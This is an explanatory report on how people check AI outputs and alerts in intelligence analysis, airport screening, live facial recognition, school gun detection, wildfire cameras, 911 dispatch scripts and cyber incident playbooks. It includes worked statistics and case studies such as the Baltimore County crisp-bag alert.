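In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, a former US government analyst who now works for an AI company, points out that an analyst who pastes material into an AI tool knows what she left out, but her reviewer doesn't. He wants every intelligence product to include a record of the original question, the sources and their limitations, the evidence for and against, earlier judgements, and which of the AI's suggestions the analyst accepted or rejected. Suitor's company has a commercial interest in the subject,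 but his point about the reviewer holds whichever software an agency buys.

A summary can also hide differences between sources. Suppose the 15 reports include an intercepted order, a claim by a paid informant who has exaggerated before, and several anonymous posts. An analyst who reads them separately will probably trust the order most. A summary that opens with "reporting indicates that missile units are moving" presents them all with the same confidence.

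Repetition makes this worse, because several reports may come from one original source. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% probability that the missiles are moving, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each report is three times as likely to appear if they are moving as if they are not. Five independent reports multiply the odds by three five times:

(1 / 9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or a probability of about 96%

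If all five repeat one informant, they should count only once:

(1 / 9) × 3 = 1 / 3, or a probability of 25%

A summary that mentions "five reports" but omits that they all came from one informant could make an unlikely event look almost certain. A better tool would group claims by their original source, show what is known about each source's reliability, and list the documents it didn't use.

Policymakers have always depended on analysts to decide what to leave out. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as a delegation in which policymakers hand over the work of gathering information and making sense of it. A policymaker can ask an analyst why she discounted the informant. A language model will also produce an answer to that question, but the answer may not be the real reason its summary included or omitted the informant's claim.

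AI might preserve more of analysts' reasoning than agencies do now. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that finished documents omit the alternative explanations an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. AI tools could help analysts record these steps in a searchable log. The log would be an improvement if analysts used it to challenge conclusions, but it would make little difference if nobody had time to read it.

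### Should agencies redesign the process around AI?

Some current and former CIA officers think that adding AI to existing steps is not enough. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, propose replacing the usual sequence with teams of people and AI that collect, analyse and distribute information at the same time. The article gives its authors' views, not official policy. It sets out three phases:

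- AI first automates repetitive work, and officers oversee it and verify its output.
- It then becomes a collaborator that combines many kinds of data and generates new data to fill gaps, while officers guide the hypotheses.
- In the final phase, it monitors world events, develops strategies, and finds and exploits opportunities to influence adversaries. Officers concentrate on oversight, ethics, strategy and final decisions.

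Grunspan and colleagues argue that the old process was not designed for today's volume of data or the speed governments now need, and they fear that rivals will adapt faster. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier also argues for radical change, warning that US intelligence could otherwise become obsolete. These concerns are reasonable, but they show only that the existing process has problems. Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on substantial advances in AI, and they do not test it.

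The human role in the third phase is also unclear, because the article describes AI exploiting opportunities autonomously but leaves the final decision to people. If the system must wait for approval, it loses some of the speed that is meant to justify the change. If it acts by itself, the officer is only on the loop, and a covert attempt to influence a foreign government may be impossible to undo.

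A different danger in the second phase is that readers may mistake the AI's estimates for observations. Suppose no satellite passed over a missile base on Tuesday, and the AI estimates that the launchers stayed where they were. If the estimate loses its label, a later reader may not realize that there was no observation that day and that the launchers could have moved.

Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that the proposal blurs the line between analysis and advocacy for a policy or operation. A team that designs an operation to discourage the missile deployment, for example, has a reason to conclude that the operation worked. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by having a separate team assess the operation, but that would add handovers, which the proposal is meant to reduce.

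Analysts' reasoning may change even if agencies never adopt such an ambitious plan. If a language model suggests the first three explanations for some troop movements, it influences which evidence the analyst looks for next. She may test the three carefully and never think of a fourth. Someone reviewing the final text would probably miss this influence, because it occurs before there is any conclusion to check.

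Analysts in an office who all rely on the same model may also begin to think alike. Suppose three analysts are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If all three adopt the answers of one model that is also right 80% of the time, that figure falls to 80%. Their agreement will look just as convincing, and may look more convincing if advisers in other departments have asked the same model. Groupthink, in which a group fails to question a shared view, would be harder to spot because the agreement seems to come from separate people.

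Junior analysts could lose the practice that makes them good reviewers. They learn partly by defending weak drafts to senior colleagues, and if a model fixes the draft first, that debate may not happen. However, the model could give them more practice if a supervisor asked them to find the flaws in its answer.

In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) calls for training in AI literacy. Training can teach analysts where these systems fail, but in the trial in Pakistan, doctors with AI training still scored much lower when the advice was flawed. Agencies would probably also need to change how they review work. They could label the passages that AI wrote, assign someone to argue against each important draft using the original sources, and try more than one model. A second model's agreement should not count as independent confirmation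 if it read the same misleading reports.

### Why is it hard to measure whether analysis has improved?

A cardiac arrest registry can show fairly soon whether a dispatcher was right, but an intelligence agency may wait years to learn whether a foreign leader had decided to build a weapon, and it may never find out. For outsiders, both the judgement and the outcome may also be secret.

Even a known outcome doesn't prove that a judgement was good or bad. If an analyst gives an invasion a 20% chance and it happens, she may still have been right, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Warnings can also change the outcome. If a government learns of a planned attack and reinforces its border, and the attacker then gives up, a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

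Agencies can score many judgements together if analysts state probabilities and define what would count as the event happening. But major attacks and invasions are rare, so a test of warnings would have to run for a very long time or use less important questions. Suppose analysts get 70% of yes-or-no questions right without AI and 75% with it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 1,250 judgements in each group. An office that produced five suitable judgements a week would need almost ten years to complete the trial, and would replace its software many times during that period.

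Testing a model on old cases would provide answers sooner. The contractor-sponsored article in DefenseScoop suggests giving a model historical data from events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis or the attacks of 11 September 2001, then comparing its output with what happened. But a language model's training data probably includes many accounts of both. A fair test must use an event that happened after the model's training ended and include only the documents that analysts had at the time.

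An adversary can park fake launchers where satellites will see them, or spread the same false story through dozens of websites. DefenseScoop describes a continuing contest between people who make false material and people who build tools to detect it. An AI system that did well in tests on past deceptions may therefore fail on new ones.

No public experiment seems to compare working intelligence analysts with and without AI. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. Their study of West Point cadets and the earlier nine-country survey tested quick identification of aircraft, a very different task from weighing conflicting reports over several days.

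An agency could test how well analysts catch errors in AI summaries without waiting for events to show who was right. It could give them summaries of real archived reports with planted faults, such as leaving out a report that contradicts the conclusion or counting one informant as five. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, would also get a list of the documents the summary left out and the original source of each claim. The agency could then count how many faults each group found and how many sound conclusions each group wrongly rejected. Analysts might read more carefully than usual if they knew they were being tested, so the agency should also slip some of these cases into ordinary work and correct them before they reach a policymaker.

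## How well do people check alerts from cameras, scanners and sensors?

People who check images can reject most of a machine's false alarms, but they often miss threats that rarely appear. A correct rejection doesn't always reach the people who are about to act on the alert. In October 2025, police in Maryland drew their guns on a student and handcuffed him more than 15 minutes after safety staff had cancelled the alert about him.

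### Why screeners miss rare weapons

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs. They miss a larger share of these weapons when few bags contain one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in what *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as an artificial baggage screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

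Real weapons are far rarer than that. At the TSA's rate of about one firearm for every 314,000 carry-on bags, a screener who examined 1,000 bags a shift would see a firearm roughly every 314 shifts, which is more than a year's work. Nobody could run an experiment at that rate, because each participant would have to view hundreds of thousands of images to see one target. Training doesn't seem to make people immune to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found it in TSA officers.

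*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. This figure is extreme, and the rarity of targets may not be the only cause, since people who carry weapons on purpose try to hide them.

Research on eye movements helps explain the misses. When targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms, as a program does when someone raises its threshold. Some of this is sensible, because a suspicious shape is less likely to be a gun when guns are rare. But the right threshold also depends on how much harm a miss would do, and screeners can't judge parts of a bag they haven't looked at.

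Earlier research on watchkeeping used signals that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the screener moves on. The screener therefore usually has a chance to find any weapon, although a growing queue may leave less time to look.

The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including making people answer more slowly, having two people search together and adding other targets that appeared often. *Individual differences* reports that only one change helped people find more of the rare targets. People were given short bursts of images with many targets, with feedback on their performance. This also increased false alarms, which at an airport would mean more bag searches and longer queues.

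### Test images among real bags

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener should respond as if the threat were real, and then learns whether she was right. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes apparent threats more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Airports also use the results to measure screeners' performance.

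Airports rarely learn about the real weapons their screeners miss, but they know which test images contain weapons. If a screener finds the weapon in 85 out of 100 of these images, her true detection rate for such images is probably between 77% and 91%.

That rate applies to real threats only if the test images resemble them. If an inserted knife has an unnaturally sharp outline, screeners may learn to look for the outline. The stored images also can't include a bomb design that nobody has seen before.

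It is less clear that test images help screeners find real threats. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, adding common targets did not help people find rare ones, so a screener who sees test guns every hour might still miss a bomb. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each case. Test images may still be worth using if they are much cheaper than a second screener.

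### When software marks the bag

Automatic explosives detection marks parts of an X-ray image that may contain explosive material and leaves the decision to the screener. Developers have also built software that detects guns and knives. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that few studies have examined how screeners work with these aids.

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares security inspectors' decisions with those of a contraband detector on 33,819 X-ray images. An expert reviewed the images to establish which decisions were correct.

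| | Inspectors | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Images with contraband correctly rejected, out of 8,627 | 7,787 (90.3%) | 8,288 (96.1%) |
| Harmless images wrongly rejected, out of 25,192 | 1,224 (4.9%) | 4,952 (19.7%) |

The software caught contraband in 840 images that the inspectors cleared, and the inspectors caught it in 339 that the software cleared. The counts include no image in which both missed contraband, though we would expect about 38 if their mistakes were independent. The expert may have missed the contraband in such images too, so both sensitivities may be slightly too high.

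If the inspectors had checked the software's alarms and made the same judgements, they would have dismissed 4,473 of its 4,952 false alarms (90%), but also 840 of its 8,288 correct ones. They would have missed about one image with contraband for every five false alarms they removed, which is a poor trade-off if the contraband is a bomb.

Contraband was present in about a quarter of these images. If it were present in one bag in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, the inspectors would remove about 1,800 false alarms for each correct one they dismissed. But about 99.5% of the software's alarms would be false, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that inspectors would then dismiss a larger share of the correct ones. Automation bias could have the opposite effect, with the mark on the image making inspectors less likely to dismiss an alarm.

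An airport could avoid wrong dismissals by opening every bag this software marks, which would be about one bag in five. Alternatively, it could test screeners' judgement with threat image projection, by marking half of the test explosives at random and counting how many marked and unmarked ones the screeners find. It should also mark some harmless bags to measure how often screeners accept false alarms.

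### Facial recognition, from camera to arrest

Live facial recognition searches a crowd for people on a police watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's system converts each face that passes a camera into biometric data and compares it with images, mainly custody photographs, of about 17,000 people on the list. If it finds a possible match, it alerts an officer, who may be in a van nearby or monitoring remotely. Officers on the street can then stop the person.

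The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes two alerts during an operation in Victoria, central London. After the first, officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. The police later said he was on the watchlist because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, after the second alert, officers handcuffed a man and took him into custody.

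A correct match does not always lead to an arrest. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists outcomes for each operation. In six operations between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, the cameras scanned 116,308 faces and raised 55 alerts. The force recorded all 55 as correct, though it confirmed only 52. Of those 52, 14 led to an arrest and 25 to another outcome, and officers took no action on the other 13.

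Forces often quote the number of false alerts per face scanned, which is tiny because almost nobody who walks past is on the list. The share of alerts that are false is more relevant to somebody the police have just stopped. The two figures can differ enormously:

| | Faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | At least 962 | 10 | 0.0003% | At most 1% |
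| British Transport Police pilot | Over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Greater Manchester Police, six operations | 116,308 | 55 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The figure of 962 is the number of arrests reported in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). If each arrest followed at least one correct alert, there were at least 962 correct alerts. Many correct alerts probably led to no arrest, as in Manchester, so the share of false alerts in London is probably well below 1%. The transport police figures come from *Metro* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

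The two London forces had the same false alert rate per face, but the transport police's only alert was wrong. At the Metropolitan Police's arrest rate, 330,000 faces would have produced about 100 arrests. The transport police may have used a very different watchlist, or few wanted people may have passed through the stations. The system may also have missed some who did.

In a more recent six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police attached cameras to lampposts and other street furniture. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests from over 470,000 faces scanned, or about one arrest for every 2,700 faces, compared with one for every 3,100 in the annual figures. The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026.

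### How well do officers check a match?

There is very little public data on how well people check these alerts. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports eight false identifications by the Metropolitan Police's system, four of which led officers to check the person. Officers presumably rejected the other four on the screen or didn't reach the person in time. Even if they rejected all four, eight cases are so few that the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The force has published totals of eight, 10 and 12 false alerts, perhaps for different periods.

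An officer on the street can ask for a name and look at identity documents, which should catch many of the remaining mistakes. But by then the police have already stopped an innocent person. According to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*, the system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner, as a suspect. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the force's use of the technology in court and lost in April 2026.

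Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's work on live facial recognition, told reporters that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. According to SC Media, campaigners cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match, though that case may have involved stored images rather than live cameras. Research cited by Computer Weekly suggests that the technology changes whom officers find suspicious, in ways that weaken the human check. For example, an officer who expects to meet a wanted man may read ordinary nervousness as guilt.

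The BBC reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts involved black people, and that the force does not consider this imbalance statistically significant. Even with so few alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of false alerts involving black people is 44% to 97%, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation if black people made up much less than 44% of those the cameras scanned.

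Even if the difference is real, the software may not be less accurate for black faces. If black people are over-represented on the watchlist, the software has more similar faces to confuse with a black passer-by's. The force could separate these explanations by publishing the make-up of the watchlist and the false alert rate for each ethnic group.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Omnilert, software that searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged him.

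Omnilert's own monitoring team checked the image first. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that it closely resembled someone holding a gun, so the team forwarded it. The district's safety staff also received a short video and the camera's location. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

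| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert arrives for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

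The police drew their guns, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found the crisp bag.

The alert had gone to five people in the school system, including the principal, and 10 in the police department before the district made its decision. The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education on how the principal missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in a separate text message, which someone studying the image could easily overlook. She noticed it only after the police told her that they had cleared the school grounds.

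The district's reviewers therefore made the right decision within two minutes, but the principal still reached the police by another route. Her call was also very likely to be a mistake, because fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the district had received since 2023 needed the police.

CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program had done what it was supposed to do. That is a fair defence of the detector, which is designed to send doubtful images to people. But the district had also chosen who would see alerts that its own safety office had not yet confirmed.

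Four students sued the company, the county, the police and the school district in November 2026, Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*. Their lawyer says the officers had photographs of Allen with the crisps. The lawsuit alleges that the officers failed to look at the picture before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. Omnilert responded that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

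The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which looks for objects and doesn't consider race. Allen is black, and his grandfather asks whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students. The finding is about the software, so it doesn't settle that question. Software that doesn't consider race can still make more mistakes for one group than another, so comparing its error rates across racial groups would be a better test.

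The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, viewing alerts in an app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. A stronger measure would be to send an alert only to the reviewers until they confirm it. At Kenwood, that would have delayed everyone else's alert by about two minutes. The delay could be very dangerous if a student really had a gun, so a district might reasonably reject the measure. It would then need a dependable way to call off the police.

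Baltimore City's separate school system uses scanners at the entrances to 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning, or roughly 4,200, set off an alert. Nearly all the alerts are for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. Staff can resolve an alert by looking in the bag, but they may look less carefully after checking thousands of laptops.

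### Wildfire cameras

ALERTCalifornia, a programme run by the University of California, San Diego, has about 1,300 cameras watching for wildfires. Each site has two cameras. One turns a full circle every two minutes while software checks its images for smoke. When the software detects what looks like smoke, it alerts a command centre, where staff decide whether the images show a wildfire, a farmer burning waste or fog moving through a valley. Emergency staff can turn the second camera towards the spot and zoom in, according to Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026). They can then decide how many crews to send and whether to use aircraft.

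Arizona uses a similar check. In March 2026, a camera in a national forest detected what looked like smoke. Human analysts confirmed that it was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and largest electricity company. Firefighters contained the fire, later called the Diamond Fire, before it grew past seven acres. *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports this case and the electricity company's estimate that alerts arrive on average about 45 minutes before the first 911 call. The founder of ALERTCalifornia says in *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection* (The Malibu Times) that the lead can reach two and a half hours.

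These figures come from people who run or buy the systems, and they don't measure how much less land burns. The average may also depend heavily on a few remote fires with nobody nearby to report them. In a suburb, a resident might report a fire within minutes.

Published counts of California's early wildfire detections differ, though both come from Phillip SeLegue of Cal Fire, the state's fire agency. He said that the cameras detected 915 fires in 2025 before the public reported them, according to KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California* quotes him as saying that the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires that year, more than half of them before any 911 call, which would be over 1,800. The two statements may count different kinds of fire or alert, but the lower figure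 is safer to use until the agency explains the difference.

False alarms are even harder to assess. The founder of ALERTCalifornia says human review keeps the number low, but gives no rate. Pano AI, which supplies Arizona's cameras, has a person check every alert before sending it to customers. Its chief executive recalls that the system mistook a snow blower for smoke in an early case.

Even very accurate software could produce many false alarms at this scale. California's system processes more than seven million images a day. If it wrongly flagged one in every 100,000, staff would have to dismiss about 70 false alarms a day, compared with about 10 fires a day (3,600 a year). Checking each alert for a few minutes would use only a small part of a 45-minute lead, so it makes sense to keep a person in the loop. An earthquake warning with a seven-second lead doesn't leave enough time for a person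 to check it.

### Can the reviewer see more, and does a rejection hold?

A reviewer can correct a machine more easily with evidence the machine did not have. Fire staff can get it by turning a camera, which harms nobody. At an airport it may require opening a bag, and in facial recognition it may require stopping somebody in the street. At Kenwood, the officers confirmed that there was no gun by searching teenagers they had handcuffed. When the extra evidence comes from the response itself, staff have already stopped or searched an innocent person by the time they find the error. Agencies should therefore use less intrusive sources first, such as a second camera angle or a longer video.

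The consequences of a wrong rejection differ too. If fire staff mistake smoke for fog, the camera photographs the same place again two minutes later, when the plume may be larger. A screener who clears a bag with a weapon in it may not see the bag again before it goes onto the aircraft.

A reviewer's decision to reject a false alarm is easiest to enforce when nothing happens without the reviewer's approval. If fire crews wait for the command centre to send them, staff can stop a false alarm by not sending anyone. At Kenwood, 15 people already had the alert when it was cancelled, and any of them could restart the response, as one did. A school district could test for this weakness by sending a clearly labelled practice alert, cancelling it a minute later and then asking each recipient whether the alert was still active.

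## How are procedures standardised around these systems?

Agencies standardise their work by writing down what staff must ask, do and record in each kind of case. Two callers who describe the same chest pain should get the same response, whoever answers. Written procedures also help emergency centres train new staff, which they constantly need to do. Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* cites a 2023 study that found a 25% vacancy rate in US dispatch centres. Written procedures also let auditors compare what a dispatcher did with what the procedure required, and let agencies exchange records without misunderstanding each other.

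A bad rule causes the same mistake on every shift. That makes it more harmful than one person's bad habit, but also easier to find and correct.

Standards for data, decisions and oversight do different jobs:

- A data standard sets out what a record contains and what each entry means. If one centre enters "unconscious" only for patients who don't respond at all, and another includes drowsy ones, a model trained on both sets of records will learn from a muddle.
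- A decision standard links facts to an action, such as sending an ambulance with lights and sirens to anyone who is struggling to breathe.
- An oversight standard covers the AI system itself, including who approves it, who tests it and who may switch it off.

An agency can have excellent standards for making decisions but none for overseeing its AI systems. For example, a call centre might have a script for every medical complaint but nobody with the authority to turn off a program that has started giving bad advice.

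### Medical dispatch scripts

Many North American call centres use a script that turns a caller's answers into a priority code. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DispatchMAS*, divide a call into six phases, following the US national training curriculum:

1. The dispatcher asks for the location, who the patient is and what has happened.
2. She asks about dangers at the scene and how serious the patient's condition is.
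3. She sends an ambulance or other help.
4. She passes on new details as she learns them.
5. She tells the caller what to do until help arrives, such as chest compressions or pressing on a wound.
6. She ends the call once the ambulance crew takes over.

In the early phases, she also picks a chief complaint, which determines the next questions. Li and colleagues identified 32 complaints in the curriculum and related guidance. The table shows how a very simplified script for chest pain might work, using invented codes.

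| Answers | Code | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Not awake, not breathing normally | 1 | Ambulance and doctor with lights and sirens, instructions for chest compressions |
| Awake, struggling to breathe | 2 | Ambulance with lights and sirens |
| Awake, breathing normally, sore only where a ball hit him yesterday | 3 | Call back from a nurse |

The dispatcher enters the caller's answers, and the script produces the code from them. A wrong code can therefore come from a caller's mistake, a wrong entry or a bad rule, and an auditor can tell these apart only if the centre keeps both the call recording and the entries.

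An AI alert could change the code or prompt the dispatcher to ask another question. The question seems safer in most cases. If a program like Copenhagen's detects a possible cardiac arrest after the caller has said that the patient is breathing, the dispatcher could ask the caller to say "now" at each breath. Long gaps between breaths would change the answer about breathing, and the script would then raise the priority in the usual way. The question takes a few seconds, but it gives the dispatcher new evidence, so she does not have to weigh an unexplained alert against what she has already heard.

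The record should show when the alert appeared, the answers before and after it, the code the script produced and the response the dispatcher sent. If the response didn't match the code, she should record why. Without the time of the alert, nobody can tell later whether she ignored the alert or had already acted before it appeared.

A dispatcher can follow the script correctly and still send the wrong response. Li and colleagues cite research that found scripts had limited sensitivity for cardiac arrest and only modest success in predicting which patients need advanced care. A centre should therefore measure its script's errors as well as its software's. Software also doesn't necessarily make dispatchers more consistent. In Seattle, software prompts left the differences between dispatchers unchanged.

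Simulated calls are a cheap way to test a new script before it affects real callers. Li and colleagues simulated calls with one language model as the caller and another as the dispatcher. Four doctors assessed 100 of these calls and found that the simulated dispatcher gave advice in 91% and contacted the correct additional services in 94%. The simulation used no real emergency calls, so it can't show how the model would perform with frightened people. But a centre could use a similar simulation to check whether a reordered set of questions leaves out a vital one.

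### Incident-response playbooks

In network defence, a playbook lists the steps for handling one kind of incident. The main US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It replaced a handbook that described a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and post-incident review.

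NIST explains that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and teams usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons held until the final review may come too late for the next attack. The new guidance therefore recommends sharing many lessons as soon as somebody learns them. It also leaves each organisation to write its own detailed instructions, because these change too often and vary too much between organisations for a single fixed document.

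The guidance groups the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and prevention, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. For illustration, a playbook for a malicious file on an employee's laptop could use the last three as follows.

| Step | What AI might supply | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: decide whether this is an incident | A verdict and a summary of the evidence | The evidence she checked, her decision and the time |
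| Respond: cut the laptop off from the network | A recommendation, or the action itself | Who or what acted, and who authorised it |
| Respond: look for other affected machines | Suggested searches | Every search, including those that found nothing |
| Recover: clean the laptop and return it | A draft report | Corrections to the draft, and how she knows the file is gone |

The first step matters most, because the others follow only if somebody decides that an incident has happened. NIST calls any observable occurrence on a computer system an event. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently threatens the system or its information, or one that breaks security rules. NIST makes incident handlers responsible for verifying that an incident has occurred. Software that closes an alert by itself is deciding that no incident has occurred, so it should leave the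 same record: the evidence it used, the version that made the decision and the time.

NIST also notes that an organisation's leaders may keep the authority to take high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service. A playbook should therefore list what an analyst may do alone and what needs a manager's approval, with a telephone number that somebody answers at night. The same limits should apply to the analyst's software, so if she may not shut down the payment system, an AI agent working for her shouldn't have the access to do it.

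### Sources and uncertainty in intelligence

US intelligence agencies share rules on how analysts must describe their evidence and doubts. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces these rules to a law that drew on official inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out the main rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

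An analyst who writes about a possible missile deployment has to do several things under the directive. She describes the quality of her sources, including their age, their possible motives and the chance that someone is deceiving her. She separates information from assumptions and from her own judgements, and explains what would change if an important assumption proved wrong. She considers other explanations, and points out whether her judgement differs from earlier ones. When she states how likely something is, she has to use a standard term:

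| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also allows a second set of terms with the same ranges, such as "remote" for 1–5%.

Analysts rate confidence separately from likelihood, based on how good the evidence and reasoning are, and may not state the two in the same sentence. If the five reports of missile movements all repeat one informant, the probability that the missiles are moving is 25%, which is "unlikely" rather than "almost certain". A careful analyst would write that the missiles are unlikely to be moving, then add in another sentence that she has low confidence because all five reports come from one informant.

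The directive does not mention AI, but its rules apply to a product that AI helped to write. Developers often call a model's score its "confidence", which can mislead analysts who follow these rules. If an image classifier gives a score of 0.96 for a missile launcher, the score is a likelihood only if the developers have calibrated it. An analyst who reported it as "high confidence" would be making a claim about the quality of the evidence, and the score doesn't support that claim.

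Newer rules cover AI as a source. Federal News Network reports that on 2 December 2024, ODNI signed a standard for citing public and commercial information, including AI services. According to Pangea Research, this version was the first with citation rules for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. Babel Street, which sells tools for this kind of research, offers a sample citation that names the AI platform and gives the full prompt. The prompt alone may not be enough, because the same question can get a different answer the next day, so the analyst should also keep the answer, the date and the model version.

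ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* governs the AI systems themselves and requires each agency to designate a chief AI officer. It prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias in AI and refers readers to the analytic standards for bias in analysis. Under this division, a summary tool that regularly omits reports contradicting the majority could go uncorrected, because its technical managers may consider the omissions an analytic problem while analysts consider them a technical one.

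ODNI requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year and to review finished products against them. But a product could appear to meet every standard even if the analyst accepted a language model's conclusion and worked backwards to justify it. People also use the standard terms differently. The National Intelligence University found that guidance on confidence levels always put most weight on the quality of sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. "Moderate confidence" may therefore mean different things in two offices, and a model trained on products from both would learn the inconsistency.

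### Which advice is binding?

Emergency call centres have much less guidance. CISA's fact sheet advises them to write an AI implementation plan, list the data they hold and how they use it, encrypt it, and limit access to people who need it. It also suggests assessing the risks of AI as part of the plan for keeping the centre running in a crisis, and preparing for faked voices and false caller numbers. This security advice is sensible, but the fact sheet sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't explain what a dispatcher should do when she disagrees with the software.

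Professional bodies are still working on more detailed advice. In October 2025, APCO, which represents emergency communications staff, announced an AI standard planned to cover training, cyber security, ethics, law and support for dispatchers' mental health, among other subjects. APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, which includes news up to September 2026, still lists the standard as a working group project.

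In June 2026, APCO also agreed to put its call-handling protocols into a product from GovWorx, a company that sells AI to emergency centres. The partnership may help dispatchers find the right protocol faster. But APCO is also writing a standard for AI products, so it should explain how it keeps that work separate from its partnership with a company that sells them.

The National Emergency Number Association (NENA), another professional body, doesn't seem to have issued a standard on AI. The Independent Tribune reports its head of standards' opinion that people who call 911 in an emergency should hear a reassuring, competent human voice. Even NENA's formal standards leave room for local differences. NENA (2025) warns in its standard on cooperation with the 988 crisis line that the guidelines may not fit every state, and encourages readers to consult local law, policy and protocols.

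| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ODNI's analytic standards, citation standard and AI directive | Binding on US intelligence agencies |
| NIST's incident-response guidance | Recommendations; organisations can choose another model |
| CISA's fact sheet | Advice |
| NENA's standard on the 988 line | Guidance that leaves room for state law and local policy |
| APCO's AI standard | In preparation |
| A centre's own script or playbook | Binding on its staff if their employer makes it so |

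In practice, then, a dispatcher's employer decides most of what she must do with an AI alert.

### When AI checks the dispatcher

AI can also check whether people follow the procedure. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) describes a Californian city that receives about 600,000 emergency calls a year. Under national standards, supervisors should review at least 2% of them, or 12,000. The city plans to have a GovWorx program score every call instead, for professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgement. Supervisors will examine the calls the program flags and coach the dispatchers, and the scores will count in staff evaluations. The system was still being piloted in February 2026. GovWorx says around 250 other centres use its technology.

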